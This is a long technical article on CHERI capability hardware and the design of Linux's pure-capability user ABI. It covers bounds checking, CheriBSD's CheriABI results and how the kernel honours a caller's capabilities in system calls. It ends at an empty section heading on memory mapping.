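# Linux on CHERI hardware: the pure-capability user ABI, kernel protection and the distance to production

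## CHERI capabilities and the kernel boundary

CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, is an extension to processor instruction sets that changes what a pointer is. On an ordinary 64-bit machine a pointer is just a number, the address of a byte in memory, and the processor has no record of which object the programmer meant it for. CHERI adds a second kind of pointer, the capability, which holds the address together with limits on where it may reach and what it may do there. The processor checks those limits on every access. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have worked on the design since 2010, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their first version extended the MIPS architecture, and versions for Arm and RISC-V followed. (Linux already uses the word "capabilities" for privileges such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN that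 a process may hold. The two are unrelated.)

C and C++ let a program write past the end of an array or keep using memory after freeing it. Attackers have exploited both kinds of bug for decades, and CHERI targets them. In *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that languages such as Rust offer a way out, but point to the huge body of C and C++ that people still use and extend every day. CHERI is meant to protect most of this code with a recompile and very little rewriting.

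Linux is one of the largest pieces of C in use, and memory bugs do the most damage in a kernel like Linux. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine and shares out memory, processor time and devices among programs. Most servers run Linux, and so do the GPU clusters that train AI models and hold their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists model theft among the major threats to such sites. It also describes breakout attacks, in which an intruder escapes from a container or virtual machine to the host underneath. Containers on one host share its kernel, so a memory bug in that kernel can make such an escape possible. CHERI is already used in AI hardware, though in a different part of the machine. *Crash course in CHERI in 10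 minutes (OMG)* (Watson, 2026) lists accelerator chips among CHERI's early industrial uses and describes "open ecosystems" on larger processors, the category that includes Linux, as a harder next step.

### Inside a capability

On a 64-bit processor, a capability is 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus one bit that the hardware stores separately. Half of the 128 bits hold a 64-bit address. The other half encode the bounds, the permissions and a field called the object type.

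The bounds are the lowest and highest addresses that the capability may access. Two full 64-bit limits would not fit in the space, and early CHERI designs used 256-bit capabilities, as Edge (2025) recounts in *CHERI with a Linux on top* from a talk by Carl Shaw of the chip designer Codasip. Current designs compress the bounds into a format similar to floating point, stored relative to the address. Small objects get bounds exact to the byte. The bounds of large objects must fall on coarser boundaries, so a memory allocator pads the object to the next boundary that the format can express. If a program moves the address too far outside the bounds, the hardware can no longer reconstruct them, and the capability becomes invalid. C forbids such pointers, but some real programs create them.

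The permissions determine whether the holder may load, store or execute, and whether it may load or store other capabilities as opposed to plain data. The object type is used for sealing. No code can alter a sealed capability or use it to access memory until something with the right authority unseals it. One part of a program can therefore pass a sealed capability to another as an opaque token, and the token it later gets back is guaranteed to be unused and unchanged. Sealing is also the basis for compartmentalisation, which confines each part of a program to the memory it has been given, because it allows controlled jumps between compartments.

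The extra bit is the validity tag, and the whole scheme depends on it. Each aligned 16-byte slot of memory has one tag, which ordinary loads and stores cannot read or set. Overwriting any byte of a stored capability with data clears the tag. An attacker who knows all 128 bits of a capability can write them to memory, but the processor will not accept the result as a pointer.

Three rules govern capabilities. A valid capability can come only from another valid one, which CHERI's designers call provenance. The new capability cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than its parent, which they call monotonicity. Finally, the processor checks every access. *Morello and the challenges of a capability-based ABI* (Brodsky, 2020) lists four conditions: the tag must be set, the access must lie within the bounds, the permissions must allow it, and the capability must not be sealed.

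Every capability must be derived from another, so the hardware supplies the first ones at startup. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) explains that the hardware clears all tags in memory and gives the firmware capabilities that span the whole address space. The firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, which passes them to the hypervisor if there is one, and so on through the operating system to the application. Each stage can narrow the capabilities it passes on. By the time an application gets a pointer to a 16-byte buffer, the pointer may cover only those 16 bytes, and the application has no sequence of instructions that can widen it.

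For one design, a formal proof supports that last claim more strongly than testing could. Grisenthwaite and colleagues report that teams at Cambridge and Edinburgh translated Arm's 62,000-line specification of its CHERI architecture into mathematics and used the Isabelle proof assistant to prove that, during normal execution, arbitrary code cannot enlarge the set of capabilities it can reach. The work uncovered three security issues before the chip went to manufacture. The proof covers the sequential specification, but not mistakes in the silicon or in an operating system that grants capabilities too freely.

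Arm's design is Morello, which is both an experimental extension of its 64-bit architecture and the board that implements it. The chip has four 2.5 GHz cores derived from Arm's Neoverse N1 server design, and the board carries 16 GB of memory. Arm had delivered around 450 boards to some 50 institutions when Grisenthwaite and colleagues wrote, and they described Morello as a prototype rather than a product. Some of its features exist only to let researchers compare alternatives. Arm said it would expect to bring a form of the technology into its mainstream architecture if the experiments made a compelling case. Most new CHERI work has since moved to RISC-V.

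### What the checks do for a C program

Here is about the smallest useful demonstration, cut down from the University of Cambridge's *Exercise an inter-stack-object buffer overflow*:

```c
#include <stddef.h>

void put(char *p, size_t i) { p[i] = 'b'; }

int main(void) {
    char buf[16];
    put(buf, sizeof buf);   /* index 16: one byte too far */
}
```

The full exercise places a second array directly after the first and stores the letter "a" in it. On ordinary RISC-V, the stray write silently changes that "a" to a "b" and the program continues. On CHERI-RISC-V, the program stops at the write with a capability bounds fault. The University of Cambridge's *Answers* go through the machine code, which changes little. The function that does the writing has four instructions in both builds, with no added comparison or branch. In the caller, the compiler inserts an instruction that takes the stack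 pointer, itself a capability, and derives from it a new one covering exactly 16 bytes. The store instruction then checks the write against those bounds. Moving the pointer one past the end, which C permits, causes no fault until the program tries to write there.

This is spatial safety, which prevents access outside the bounds of an object. CHERI's version is a little weaker than the example suggests. *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) promises that a pointer to one allocation will never reach another, but not that every overrun will fault. A write into the padding after a large object may succeed. So may a write that runs from one field of a structure into the next, since the bounds normally cover the whole allocation and the guide calls the compiler's support for narrower ones "opportunistic". The guarantee about other allocations is the one to rely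 on for security, but CHERI is less convenient for finding bugs than a tool that stops at the first wrong byte.

Temporal safety concerns pointers that outlive the memory they point to. If a program frees a block of memory and the allocator gives it to another part of the program, an old pointer to the block still works. Bounds checks don't catch this, because the old pointer is still in bounds. CHERI systems handle it by revocation. The allocator quarantines freed memory and reuses it only after a sweep of the program's memory has invalidated every capability that points into the quarantined blocks. Tags make the sweep feasible by distinguishing pointers from numbers that look like pointers. A program may still access freed memory before the sweep, but the old pointer no longer works by the time the block is reused. Revocation covers the heap, the memory that programs explicitly request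 and free, but not stale pointers to the stack. It also needs operating-system support. CheriBSD, the adapted version of FreeBSD used for most CHERI operating-system work, provides it for programs but not for its own kernel, and the guide describes CHERI Linux as having only spatial safety.

Some bugs are outside CHERI's scope. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out that CHERI does not enforce types or stop a program from reading uninitialised memory to which it holds a capability. Secrets left in a reused buffer therefore stay readable unless software wipes them.

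Everything above assumes pure-capability (purecap) code, in which every pointer is a capability, including those the programmer never sees, such as return addresses. Pointers double in size, so purecap code cannot mix freely with existing binaries. Brodsky compares the move to purecap with the move from 32-bit to 64-bit systems. Porting application source code usually takes little work. One engineer ported a KDE desktop environment of about 6 million lines in three months and changed less than 0.03% of the code. Memory allocators, language runtimes and kernels take more effort because they manipulate pointers in ways ordinary programs don't.

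The alternative is hybrid code, in which pointers are plain integers unless the programmer marks them as capabilities with `__capability`. The processor still checks accesses through integer pointers, but against a single default capability that may cover an entire program or the entire machine. This can confine a program as a whole, but it does not stop overruns within the memory that the capability covers. The programming guide says hybrid code gets "little or no memory protection" and advises against it in general. Brodsky saw a narrower use for it in low-level software, as a step towards purecap, and Arm's own Linux kernel used it in roughly this way.

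### How a kernel can undo the protection

A program cannot read a file or send a packet by itself. It has to make a system call, which means putting a request number and arguments into registers and executing a special instruction that switches the processor into the kernel. The program and the kernel must follow the same rules for which register holds what, how large each value is and how the fields of a structure are laid out. These rules are the application binary interface, or ABI. Many of the arguments are pointers. To read a file, for example, a program passes the address of a buffer and a length, and the kernel fills the buffer.

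Linux copies data into a program's memory with `copy_to_user`. In the version 4.10 source hosted at TU Dortmund, this function first runs `access_ok` on the destination range, then copies the data and returns the number of bytes it could not copy. `copy_from_user` copies data the other way and, according to Debian's *_COPY_FROM_USER(9)* (2017), fills any part it failed to copy with zeros. The range check is meant to stop a program from making the kernel overwrite kernel memory. It tests only whether the addresses lie in the part of the address space that belongs to programs, so every byte the calling program owns will pass.

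Suppose a bug makes a purecap program ask the kernel to read 64 bytes into a 16-byte buffer. If the program wrote the data itself, the hardware would stop it at byte 17. But if the kernel takes only the address from the capability and copies in the usual way, it ignores the capability's correct bounds. The range check passes, the kernel is allowed to write anywhere in the program's memory, and the copy overwrites the 48 bytes after the buffer.

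Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler there that let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, which held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it, which the user could not have done directly. Hardy's remedy was to have the caller pass a capability, which combines the name of an object with the right to use it.

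On a CHERI system, the kernel should therefore access a program's memory through the capability the program supplied, even though it holds others that reach further. The 64-byte copy then faults inside the kernel's copy routine, which can return an error. Linux's pure-capability kernel-user ABI (PCuABI), which Arm's Morello project defined, builds this rule into the system-call interface. However, some operations bypass the copy functions. The kernel calls `get_user_pages` to find the physical memory behind a program's buffer, then writes to it through its own mapping. The hardware can't check that write against the program's capability, and Brodsky warned that kernel code would need explicit checks there. The kernel also passes pointers to programs, as when `mmap` returns a capability for newly allocated memory. If that capability's bounds were too wide, the program's protection would be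 weaker from the start.

A Linux port can protect programs from their own memory bugs without protecting the kernel from its own, and vice versa. Programs are protected if they are purecap and the kernel honours their capabilities. The kernel is protected only if its internal pointers are capabilities too. As Edge describes it, Arm's Morello Linux has a hybrid kernel, which uses capabilities at the system-call level and plain integers for most internal pointers. A purecap web server on such a system cannot overrun its buffers into a neighbouring allocation, but a network driver in the kernel still can. An attacker who takes over the kernel that way can reach the memory of every program on the machine, however carefully those programs handle their pointers. Codasip's team started from the Morello kernel and then rewrote the port for RISC-V in purecap form. In August 2025 the team had Linux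 6.16 running with every kernel pointer a capability.

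## 2015 to 2020: CheriBSD's example and the choices for Linux

By the time Arm began work on Morello Linux, engineers at SRI and Cambridge had rebuilt almost all of FreeBSD's programs as purecap code. Like Linux, FreeBSD is an open-source operating system in the Unix tradition, and the two share many system calls. The engineers had also tried and abandoned one of the designs that Arm would later consider for Linux.

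### CheriABI

Davis (2026) dates CheriBSD to around 2012 in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues examined its commit history and found the first kernel support for CHERI programs in late 2013. Those programs were hybrid, apart from small sandboxes of purecap code. Work began in 2015 on CheriABI, a complete purecap environment for programs, which Davis, Watson and colleagues (2019) described in *CheriABI*.

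A compiler can put bounds on a program's local variables, but many of a program's pointers come from elsewhere, so the team had to change those sources too. One is `execve`, the system call that starts a new program in a process. The CheriABI kernel begins with a capability for the whole user part of the address space and splits it into separate capabilities for the code, the stack, the arguments and anything else it maps. Ordinary start-up code finds some of its data by reading past the end of one array into the next. Bounds would stop that, so the new start-up code gets a separate pointer to each array. The processor checks plain integer pointers against a default capability. The kernel sets this capability to null, so any instruction that still uses an integer as a pointer traps.

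The dynamic linker is another source of capabilities. It connects a program to its shared libraries at start-up by filling in a table of pointers to their functions and variables. Files on disk have no tags, so they cannot hold valid capabilities, and the linker has to create them each time the program starts. It sets the bounds for each variable from the size the compiler recorded. For example, a pointer to the string "Hello, World!" covers 14 bytes, including the terminating zero. Function pointers get looser bounds that cover all the code of their library, because compiled code jumps directly between functions and finds its variables relative to its own position.

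In system calls, the kernel reads and writes a purecap program's memory through the capability that the program passed in. The older copy routines, which take plain addresses, return an error for such programs, so if a developer forgets to convert some kernel code, the call fails visibly instead of skipping the bounds check. Copies between kernel and program also strip tags unless the code explicitly preserves them, so capabilities do not leak by accident. For calls that only store a pointer and return it later, the team enlarged the kernel's structures to hold a full capability.

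When a signal interrupts a program, the kernel saves the program's registers on its stack, runs a handler and then restores them. The saved registers now include capabilities, so the kernel must preserve their tags when it saves and restores them. The signal interface also uses small integers in place of pointers. For example, a handler with the value 1 means "ignore this signal". When an ordinary 64-bit program passes that value, the kernel must not turn it into a valid capability for address 1, so it leaves such values untagged.

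`mmap` now returns a capability that covers the requested length and has the requested permissions. But some programs reserve a region with no access and open up parts of it later. Their capability would start with no permissions, and CHERI's rules forbid adding any. So the team extended `mmap` to let a program state at the outset the maximum permissions it will need.

### What the evaluation found

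Davis and colleagues ran nearly 800 FreeBSD programs and more than 200 libraries this way, leaving out two management utilities. Most needed no source changes. The kernel needed more changes, with the team adapting 146 of the 683 source files in the test kernels and writing 26 new ones. On FreeBSD's own test suite, the purecap system passed 3,301 of 3,669 tests and failed 122, while ordinary MIPS passed 3,501 of 3,835 and failed 90. PostgreSQL passed 150 of its 167 tests on the purecap system and all 167 on MIPS. Eight of the 16 failures came from differences in sort order or from tests that assumed 4- or 8-byte pointers.

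The team measured protection with 291 small C programs that contain deliberate overruns. A few make the error through a system call, for instance by calling `getcwd` with the wrong buffer length. AddressSanitizer, in the last column, is a widely used debugging tool that adds checks in software.

| Size of overrun | Caught on ordinary MIPS | Caught by CheriABI | Caught by AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
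| Smallest possible, usually 1 byte | 4 | 279 | 276 |
| 8 bytes | 8 | 289 | 286 |
| 4,096 bytes | 175 | 291 | 286 |

CheriABI missed 12 of the smallest overruns, all of which stayed inside a single object. In a separate test, the team traced an OpenSSL server through one connection. About 90% of the server's capabilities covered less than 1 KiB and none covered more than 16 MiB, whereas any pointer in an ordinary program can reach all of the process's memory.

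Setting up a new PostgreSQL database took 6.8% longer in purecap form. With AddressSanitizer it took 3.29 times as many cycles. Individual system calls ranged from 3.4% slower for `fork` to 9.8% faster for `select`. `select` was faster because the ordinary MIPS programs ran on the same modified kernel, which had to build four capabilities from their integer arguments on every call. The figures therefore compare two kinds of program on one kernel, and do not measure how much slower the modified kernel is than stock FreeBSD. The processor, a 100 MHz design on a reconfigurable chip, was also much simpler and slower than a server core.

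All of this ran on a hybrid kernel. The start of CheriBSD's purecap kernel is harder to date. Li and colleagues put it in late 2020, based on the commit history, but Davis and colleagues had already mentioned a port to a purecap kernel in 2019, and Brodsky listed an experimental one in August 2020. The work probably took its lasting form in the public code in late 2020. CTSRD's *Project news*, from the Cambridge side of the project, records a release with purecap kernel support in August 2021.

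### Three ways to handle getcwd

In August 2020, Kevin Brodsky of Arm described the problem for Linux at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers. Linux had to run purecap programs, honour their capabilities and return properly limited ones. It also had to keep running existing 64-bit programs, but did not have to support 32-bit ones. Brodsky described the choice as a trade-off between robustness, maintainability and invasiveness.

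His running example was `getcwd`, which gets the name of the current directory. The program passes a pointer to a buffer and the buffer's size, and the kernel copies the name into the buffer.

The least invasive design leaves the kernel unchanged and adds a shim inside the program, a thin layer of translation code between the C library and the kernel. When the program calls `getcwd`, the shim checks that the capability covers the stated size, extracts the 64-bit address and makes the ordinary system call. The kernel receives a plain address instead of the capability and copies the directory's path there.

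This catches accidental mistakes but does not stop an attacker. Code in the program can skip the shim and make the ordinary system call, and the kernel will write wherever the address points. Even without an attacker, the shim has trouble with text. A file path has no stated length, so the shim must read along it to find the terminating zero, and another thread can change the path after that check but before the kernel reads it. Pointers that the kernel stores also cause trouble. With `epoll_ctl`, a program can attach a pointer to a file it is watching, and `epoll_wait` returns the pointer when an event occurs on that file. If the kernel has stored only the address, the shim needs a way to find the capability that went with it.

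Moving the shim into the kernel closes the first hole. The program now passes a real capability to `getcwd`, and code at the kernel's entry point checks the capability before passing the bare address to the unmodified `getcwd` code. The program cannot bypass this check, so the design enforces a security boundary. The problems with text and stored pointers remain. Brodsky reported that Arm had tried this design on its 64-bit architecture.

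CheriBSD's engineers began their first version of CheriABI in 2015, using generated code to check capabilities at system-call entry. They got basic purecap programs running in only a few months of part-time work, with changes to few files. But they could not check file paths safely at entry, and copying every path first would have been "enormously disruptive", so they left those checks out. Davis and colleagues say that a rejection made them reconsider. By then the compiler's support for hybrid code had improved a good deal, and they switched to carrying capabilities through the kernel.

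In that third design, the kernel passes the capability for the `getcwd` buffer unchanged from function to function until `copy_to_user` writes the directory name through it. If the name is too long for the buffer, the copy faults. The processor checks the bounds during the access itself, so there is no gap between check and use. The design also handles paths correctly, because the kernel reads them through the program's capability and faults if the text runs past the capability's bounds. It is also more exact than a shim for `getcwd`. If a program passes a 16-byte buffer but gives its size as 4,096, a shim would refuse the call even if the name were only `/tmp`, whereas in this design the call succeeds whenever the name fits.

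The kernel that carries the capability can be hybrid or purecap. In a hybrid kernel, only pointers from programs are capabilities, so the destination of the `getcwd` copy has bounds but the source, a buffer in the kernel's own memory, does not. If a kernel bug made the copy too long and the program had supplied a large buffer, the kernel would copy to the program whatever lay after the directory name in kernel memory. In a purecap kernel the source also has bounds, so the copy would fault. Brodsky called the purecap kernel the "proper" way, but expected it to bring the usual trouble of porting low-level code, and possibly a loss of speed.

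Neither version removes the need for explicit checks after `get_user_pages`, and both have the same `mmap` problem as FreeBSD. On Linux, `mprotect` changes a region's permissions but does not return a new pointer, so `mmap` has to set the permissions of the capability it returns at the start.

### Why Linux is harder than it looks

Linux seemed to have a head start. Its developers already mark pointers that come from programs with the word `__user`, so that a checking tool can flag kernel code that uses them directly. FreeBSD had no such mark, and the CheriBSD team had to hunt down user pointers by adding annotations to interfaces and following the compiler's complaints. On Linux, it might be enough to redefine `__user` as `__capability` and recompile. But the two words go in different places:

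```c
char __user *buf;           /* Linux: describes the memory */
char * __capability buf;    /* CHERI C: describes the pointer */
```

In C, a word before the asterisk describes what the pointer points to, and a word after it describes the pointer itself. `__user` marks memory as belonging to a program, but `__capability` has to mark the pointer as a capability, so Davis and colleagues thought the Linux annotations "not directly usable". Brodsky thought the redefinition "worth a try". The compiler still accepted `__capability` in its older position before the asterisk in most cases, though its developers had deprecated that form.

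The type `long` is a deeper problem. On 64-bit Linux, a `long` and an ordinary pointer are both 64 bits, and code throughout the kernel relies on this. It uses `long` for sizes and counts, for addresses that it only compares or rounds, and for pointers that it later uses to access memory. The first two uses are harmless on CHERI. The third loses the capability, because a `long` can hold the address but not the bounds, permissions or tag, and no later conversion can restore them. The compiler cannot tell these uses apart by type, so someone has to find each case. In a hybrid kernel, this is necessary only where a `long` may hold a pointer from a program, but in a purecap kernel it is necessary for every pointer. Brodsky invited the whole Linux community to "start the long war" and suggested a new integer type for user pointers.

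C has a standard integer type that can hold a pointer, `uintptr_t`, but Linux developers dislike it. In *Zettalinux* (Wilcox, 2022), Matthew Wilcox, a kernel developer at Oracle, called the belief that any pointer can go into an `unsigned long` a "cultural problem". He had run into the same obstacle as CHERI because he expected ordinary computers to need 128-bit pointers by 2035. Later that year, in a mailing-list discussion started by Vincenzo Frascino of Arm, Wilcox reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, was "completely opposed" to `uintptr_t`. Wilcox proposed widening the kernel's `long` to 128 bits along with its pointers, which would avoid a mass conversion. Frascino doubted that this would work for CHERI. Programs would keep their 64-bit `long` to save memory and time, so the kernel would still have to separate its own `long` from theirs throughout the system-call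 interface. He also thought that a `long` that could hold a whole capability, including its tag, would be devastating for performance.

Both problems occur in system calls that do many jobs. `ioctl` sends a command to a device driver, `fcntl` changes the settings of an open file, and `ptrace` lets a debugger control another process. Each takes a command number and an argument whose meaning depends on the command. For one `ioctl` command the argument may be a number, and for another the address of a structure that contains pointers. In Linux, the general `ioctl` code passes this argument to the driver as an `unsigned long`, and only the driver's code specifies whether it is a number or an address.

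A shim would need that knowledge for every command of every driver. Brodsky searched the kernel source in 2020 and found 593 places where drivers register an `ioctl` handler, not counting drivers that companies maintain outside the main source tree. He judged it almost impossible for a shim in the program to handle `ioctl` reliably. Carrying capabilities through the kernel lets each driver interpret its own argument, but someone still has to convert the drivers. This was easier in FreeBSD because it copies most `ioctl` data in one central place, although that code cannot tell which commands contain pointers and so has to preserve tags for all of them. Some Linux structures also store pointers in fields of exactly 64 bits so that 32-bit and 64-bit programs can share the same layout. Davis notes that this is common in Linux interfaces, and that such fields have to grow before they can hold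 a capability.

Linux has a mechanism called COMPAT for running programs with a different pointer size, which 64-bit kernels use to run 32-bit programs. It widens the program's 32-bit pointer to a normal `void __user *` and passes it to the normal kernel code. This works because the program's pointer is smaller than the kernel's. A 128-bit capability does not fit into a 64-bit `void __user *`, so COMPAT could not run purecap programs without a new mechanism.

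### The choice

Brodsky proposed swapping the roles. If the kernel's type for user pointers becomes a capability, purecap programs can use the main system-call interface and ordinary 64-bit programs can go through COMPAT. A 64-bit pointer fits in a capability, and the kernel can then reach all user memory through capabilities, whichever kind of program is running.

CheriBSD made the same reversal. CheriABI began as a compatibility layer adapted from FreeBSD's layer for 32-bit programs, which let the team debug it from inside a working system. This arrangement became awkward once the kernel used capabilities throughout, so CheriBSD now has a compatibility layer for ordinary 64-bit programs instead. Davis explains that any system call with a pointer argument needs code in this layer to build a capability from the integer the program supplied. The layer adds bounds where it can, but often has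 to rely on the program's own values, so an ordinary 64-bit program gains little protection from running on a CHERI kernel.

Arm reached this design on Linux in stages. In August 2020, Brodsky expected a first release that October with the ordinary 64-bit interface unchanged and a shim library in the program, while his team began to investigate carrying capabilities through the kernel. By May 2021, slides from Arm (2021) listed the 64-bit interface under COMPAT, next to an evolving purecap interface and enforcement of capability limits. The kernel was hybrid, as the CHERI Alliance's *Prior work on Linux adaptation* confirms, and Arm redefined `__user` to mean a capability. Frascino described this in 2022 as the fastest way to get purecap programs running, and said Arm did not intend it for the main Linux kernel. The new definition also stopped the kernel from compiling where developers had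 put `__user` in the wrong place, and Arm sent some of the resulting fixes to the main project.

Arm ran ordinary 64-bit programs by reusing the existing COMPAT code for 32-bit ones. In the same discussion, Arnd Bergmann, a long-time kernel developer, called this a "clever trick", but he wanted to keep the COMPAT names for 32-bit programs and add separate names for the new sizes. He also worried that Arm was defining a 128-bit interface by default and would repeat mistakes from the first 64-bit interfaces. Frascino accepted that the approach had limits, but it let the team start purecap programs from an ordinary 64-bit shell and spend time on the kernel instead of porting a shell first.

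## 2020 to 2022: the pure-capability user ABI

Arm set out the rules for purecap programs on Linux in the PCuABI specification, published on the Morello project's wiki. In September 2022, Frascino wrote that the specification was still in review and that Arm hoped to finish it by the end of October. Secondary accounts by the same team give much of the detail. Brodsky added an overview to the kernel documentation in January 2023, and in April 2024 Brodsky and Amit Kachhap posted 36 patches that made the kernel's memory calls follow the specification. The patches also show which error a program gets when it breaks a rule.

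In a kernel built for PCuABI, every pointer passed between a program and the kernel is a capability. Pointers are passed mainly in system calls, but Brodsky's 2020 slides also list signal handlers and the initial stack, where the kernel puts pointers before the program starts running.

### What a program receives at start-up

When Linux starts an ordinary 64-bit program, it puts the argument count, the arguments, the environment variables and the auxiliary vector at the top of the stack. The auxiliary vector is a list of numbered entries with facts the program needs, such as the page size. The program's start-up code gets only a stack pointer and reads upward through memory from there to find the rest.

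Under PCuABI the kernel passes these items in four registers instead. C0 holds the argument count, and C1, C2 and C3 hold capabilities for the argument array (`argv`), the environment array and the auxiliary vector. Each capability covers only its own array, so the start-up code can no longer walk from one array to the next. The specification also moves the data out of the stack into a separate mapping. When Brodsky updated the documentation in April 2024, the kernel still kept the data on the stack, but programs already had to reach `argv` through C1.

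A purecap program cannot create a pointer to its own code or variables from a bare address, so the auxiliary vector has to supply the capabilities from which the start-up code derives such pointers. A patch for the debugger gdb, *Teach gdb about additional CHERI auxv entries*, gives a short description of each:

| Entry | What it provides |
|---|---|
| `AT_CHERI_EXEC_RX_CAP` | The program's loaded image, to read and execute |
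| `AT_CHERI_EXEC_RW_CAP` | The program's writable data, if it has any |
| `AT_CHERI_INTERP_RX_CAP` and `AT_CHERI_INTERP_RW_CAP` | The same two for the dynamic linker |
| `AT_CHERI_STACK_CAP` | The stack |
| `AT_CHERI_SEAL_CAP` | Authority to seal and unseal capabilities |
| `AT_CHERI_CID_CAP` | Authority over compartment IDs, numbers that identify the running compartment to the processor |

Brodsky explains in another patch series why the last two are separate. Nearly all of a program's capabilities derive from one root, which spans the user part of the address space and carries the most permissions that `mmap` can ever grant. Those permissions do not include sealing or compartment IDs, so start-up code can keep both to itself, and no ordinary pointer will carry them. The default capability is null under the specification, as in CheriABI.

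Linux lets the stack grow, but a capability's bounds are fixed once the program has it, so the kernel reserves a fixed range of addresses for the stack. The range is 128 MB by default. An administrator can set it to anything from 256 KB to 1 GB, but a lower hard limit on the process's stack takes precedence. The stack still takes up physical memory only as it grows, and it cannot grow past the end of the range. The stack pointer and `AT_CHERI_STACK_CAP` have the same bounds, but only `AT_CHERI_STACK_CAP` can authorise changes to the mapping, such as making it read-only.

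The kernel also maps a small library called the vDSO into every process, so that a program can perform some tasks, such as reading the clock, without a system call. The program gets a capability to use the library but no authority to unmap it.

### System calls with 16-byte pointers

Morello's general-purpose registers are wide enough to hold a capability, so a pointer argument still takes one register. The ordinary 64-bit register is the lower half of the wider one. Pointers and `uintptr_t` become capabilities, while `long` and `long long` stay at 64 bits. Bergmann, replying to Brodsky's documentation, called the size of `long long` "the most surprising bit", though he could see that a wider type would cause trouble in the kernel.

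Structures change more. `clone3`, a system call that creates processes and threads, takes its arguments in a structure with eleven fields. Six can hold pointers or pointer-sized values. Capabilities must start at a multiple of 16 bytes, so the layout changes as follows:

| Field | Holds | Ordinary offset | PCuABI offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flags` | number | 0 | 0 |
| `pidfd` | pointer | 8 | 16 |
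| `child_tid` | pointer | 16 | 32 |
| `parent_tid` | pointer | 24 | 48 |
| `exit_signal` | number | 32 | 64 |
| `stack` | pointer | 40 | 80 |
| `stack_size` | number | 48 | 96 |
| `tls` | pointer | 56 | 112 |
| `set_tid` | pointer | 64 | 128 |
| `set_tid_size` | number | 72 | 144 |
| `cgroup` | number | 80 | 152 |
| Total size | | 88 | 160 |

There are now three unused gaps of 8 bytes each, after `flags`, `exit_signal` and `stack_size`. Bergmann objected to them in his exchange with Frascino. Kernel developers try to avoid such gaps because they may leak leftover kernel data when the kernel fills in a structure and copies it to a program. `clone3` does not copy its structure back, but other calls do. Arm was defining a new ABI, so it could have reordered the fields to avoid the gaps. Frascino replied that this would mean maintaining different structures for each ABI and might break assumptions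 in existing programs. His team planned to look for leaks with KMSAN, a tool that detects uses of uninitialised kernel memory. That is a weaker remedy than a layout without gaps, because KMSAN finds only the leaks that the tests trigger.

In the interfaces Arm has converted, PCuABI also widens the 64-bit number fields in which some Linux structures store pointers. Converting `bpf`, a system call for loading small programs into the kernel, took a long series of patches because it has many subcommands. Where a driver's structure still has the 64-bit field, the kernel receives only an address. According to Brodsky, the driver's `ioctl` code then has to build a capability from the user root for the operation to work. This loses the program's own bounds, so those commands are again exposed to the confused deputy problem.

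### How the kernel uses the caller's capability

The central rule, which Brodsky had already set out in 2020, is that the kernel must respect both the bounds and the permissions of the caller's capability. For example, `write` can send data from a buffer that the program holds through a read-only capability, but `read` cannot fill that buffer, even if the underlying page is writable.

Take a purecap program with this mistake, and suppose that at least 4,096 bytes are waiting to be read:

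```c
char buf[64];
ssize_t n = read(fd, buf, 4096);   /* 4,032 bytes too many */
```

Under the ordinary ABI, the kernel's address check passes and the kernel copies all 4,096 bytes. The first 64 fill the buffer and the other 4,032 overwrite whatever lies after it on the stack. `read` returns 4,096, which normally means success. Brodsky warns in the documentation that under the ordinary ABI with Morello extensions, `read` and `write` can access memory that the program's own capabilities do not cover.

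Under PCuABI the program passes the address as part of a capability, and the call proceeds like this:

1. The compiler has derived a capability for `buf` that covers exactly 64 bytes. The program puts it in register C1 and makes the system call.
2. The kernel checks the address range as before. The check passes, because it looks only at addresses.
3. The kernel passes the whole capability down to its copy routine, which stores the data through it. The first 64 bytes go in.
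4. The next store is outside the bounds, so the processor raises a fault inside the kernel.
5. The kernel already expects faults in this routine, since a program can always pass a bad address. Recovery code stops the copy and reports how many bytes are left over.

If the program was reading from a pipe, it gets `EFAULT`, Linux's error for a bad user pointer, even though 64 bytes have arrived. The usual code for files on disk instead returns the number of bytes copied before the fault, if there were any, so the program may see a successful read of 64 bytes. In both cases the memory after the buffer is untouched. If the file had only 40 bytes left, the call would return 40 under either ABI, because no store would have gone out of bounds.

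The rule works without extra effort as long as kernel code passes the original capability all the way to the copy routine. Brodsky's porting guide for driver developers lists signs that it does not: a call to `get_user_pages`, which bypasses the copy routines; a cast from a user pointer to an integer; and sometimes a direct call to `access_ok`, the address range check, because the normal copy routines already call it. In such cases the developer may have to add an explicit capability check. For `get_user_pages`, this check comes first and covers the full length, so an oversized request fails before any data moves. The guide recommends requiring only the permissions the kernel needs, so a read-only capability should pass if the kernel only reads the buffer.

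### Signals and debuggers

A signal handler can change the register values that the kernel saved in a frame on the stack. Some programs continue at a different place by overwriting the saved program counter, which on Morello is a capability called PCC.

In purecap code, a signal handler that copies a function pointer into the signal frame will cause a fault when the program resumes. Function pointers are usually sealed, so that a program can call them but not modify them. The normal call instruction unseals them automatically, but the return from a signal takes the saved capability exactly as it is. The handler therefore has to unseal the pointer first and also clear its lowest bit, which Morello uses to select an instruction set. Brodsky added a warning to the documentation in August 2023, after a colleague reported the problem.

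The rule about the caller's capability does not fit debuggers, which use `ptrace` to read and write another process's memory. A debugger's capabilities refer to its own address space, so they cannot express authority over the target's. Brodsky's guide exempts the kernel functions for this kind of access because a capability typically cannot authorise it. Linux's usual rules about who may debug whom apply instead. Brodsky explains that a debugger with the necessary privilege can also place new capabilities in the target, which the kernel derives from a root capability with every permission. Arm also had to correct how much data `PTRACE_POKEDATA` writes. It is meant to write one word into the target, but according to Brodsky's release notes, it wrote too much for purecap programs until a release based on Linux 6.1.

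### Mapping and unmapping memory

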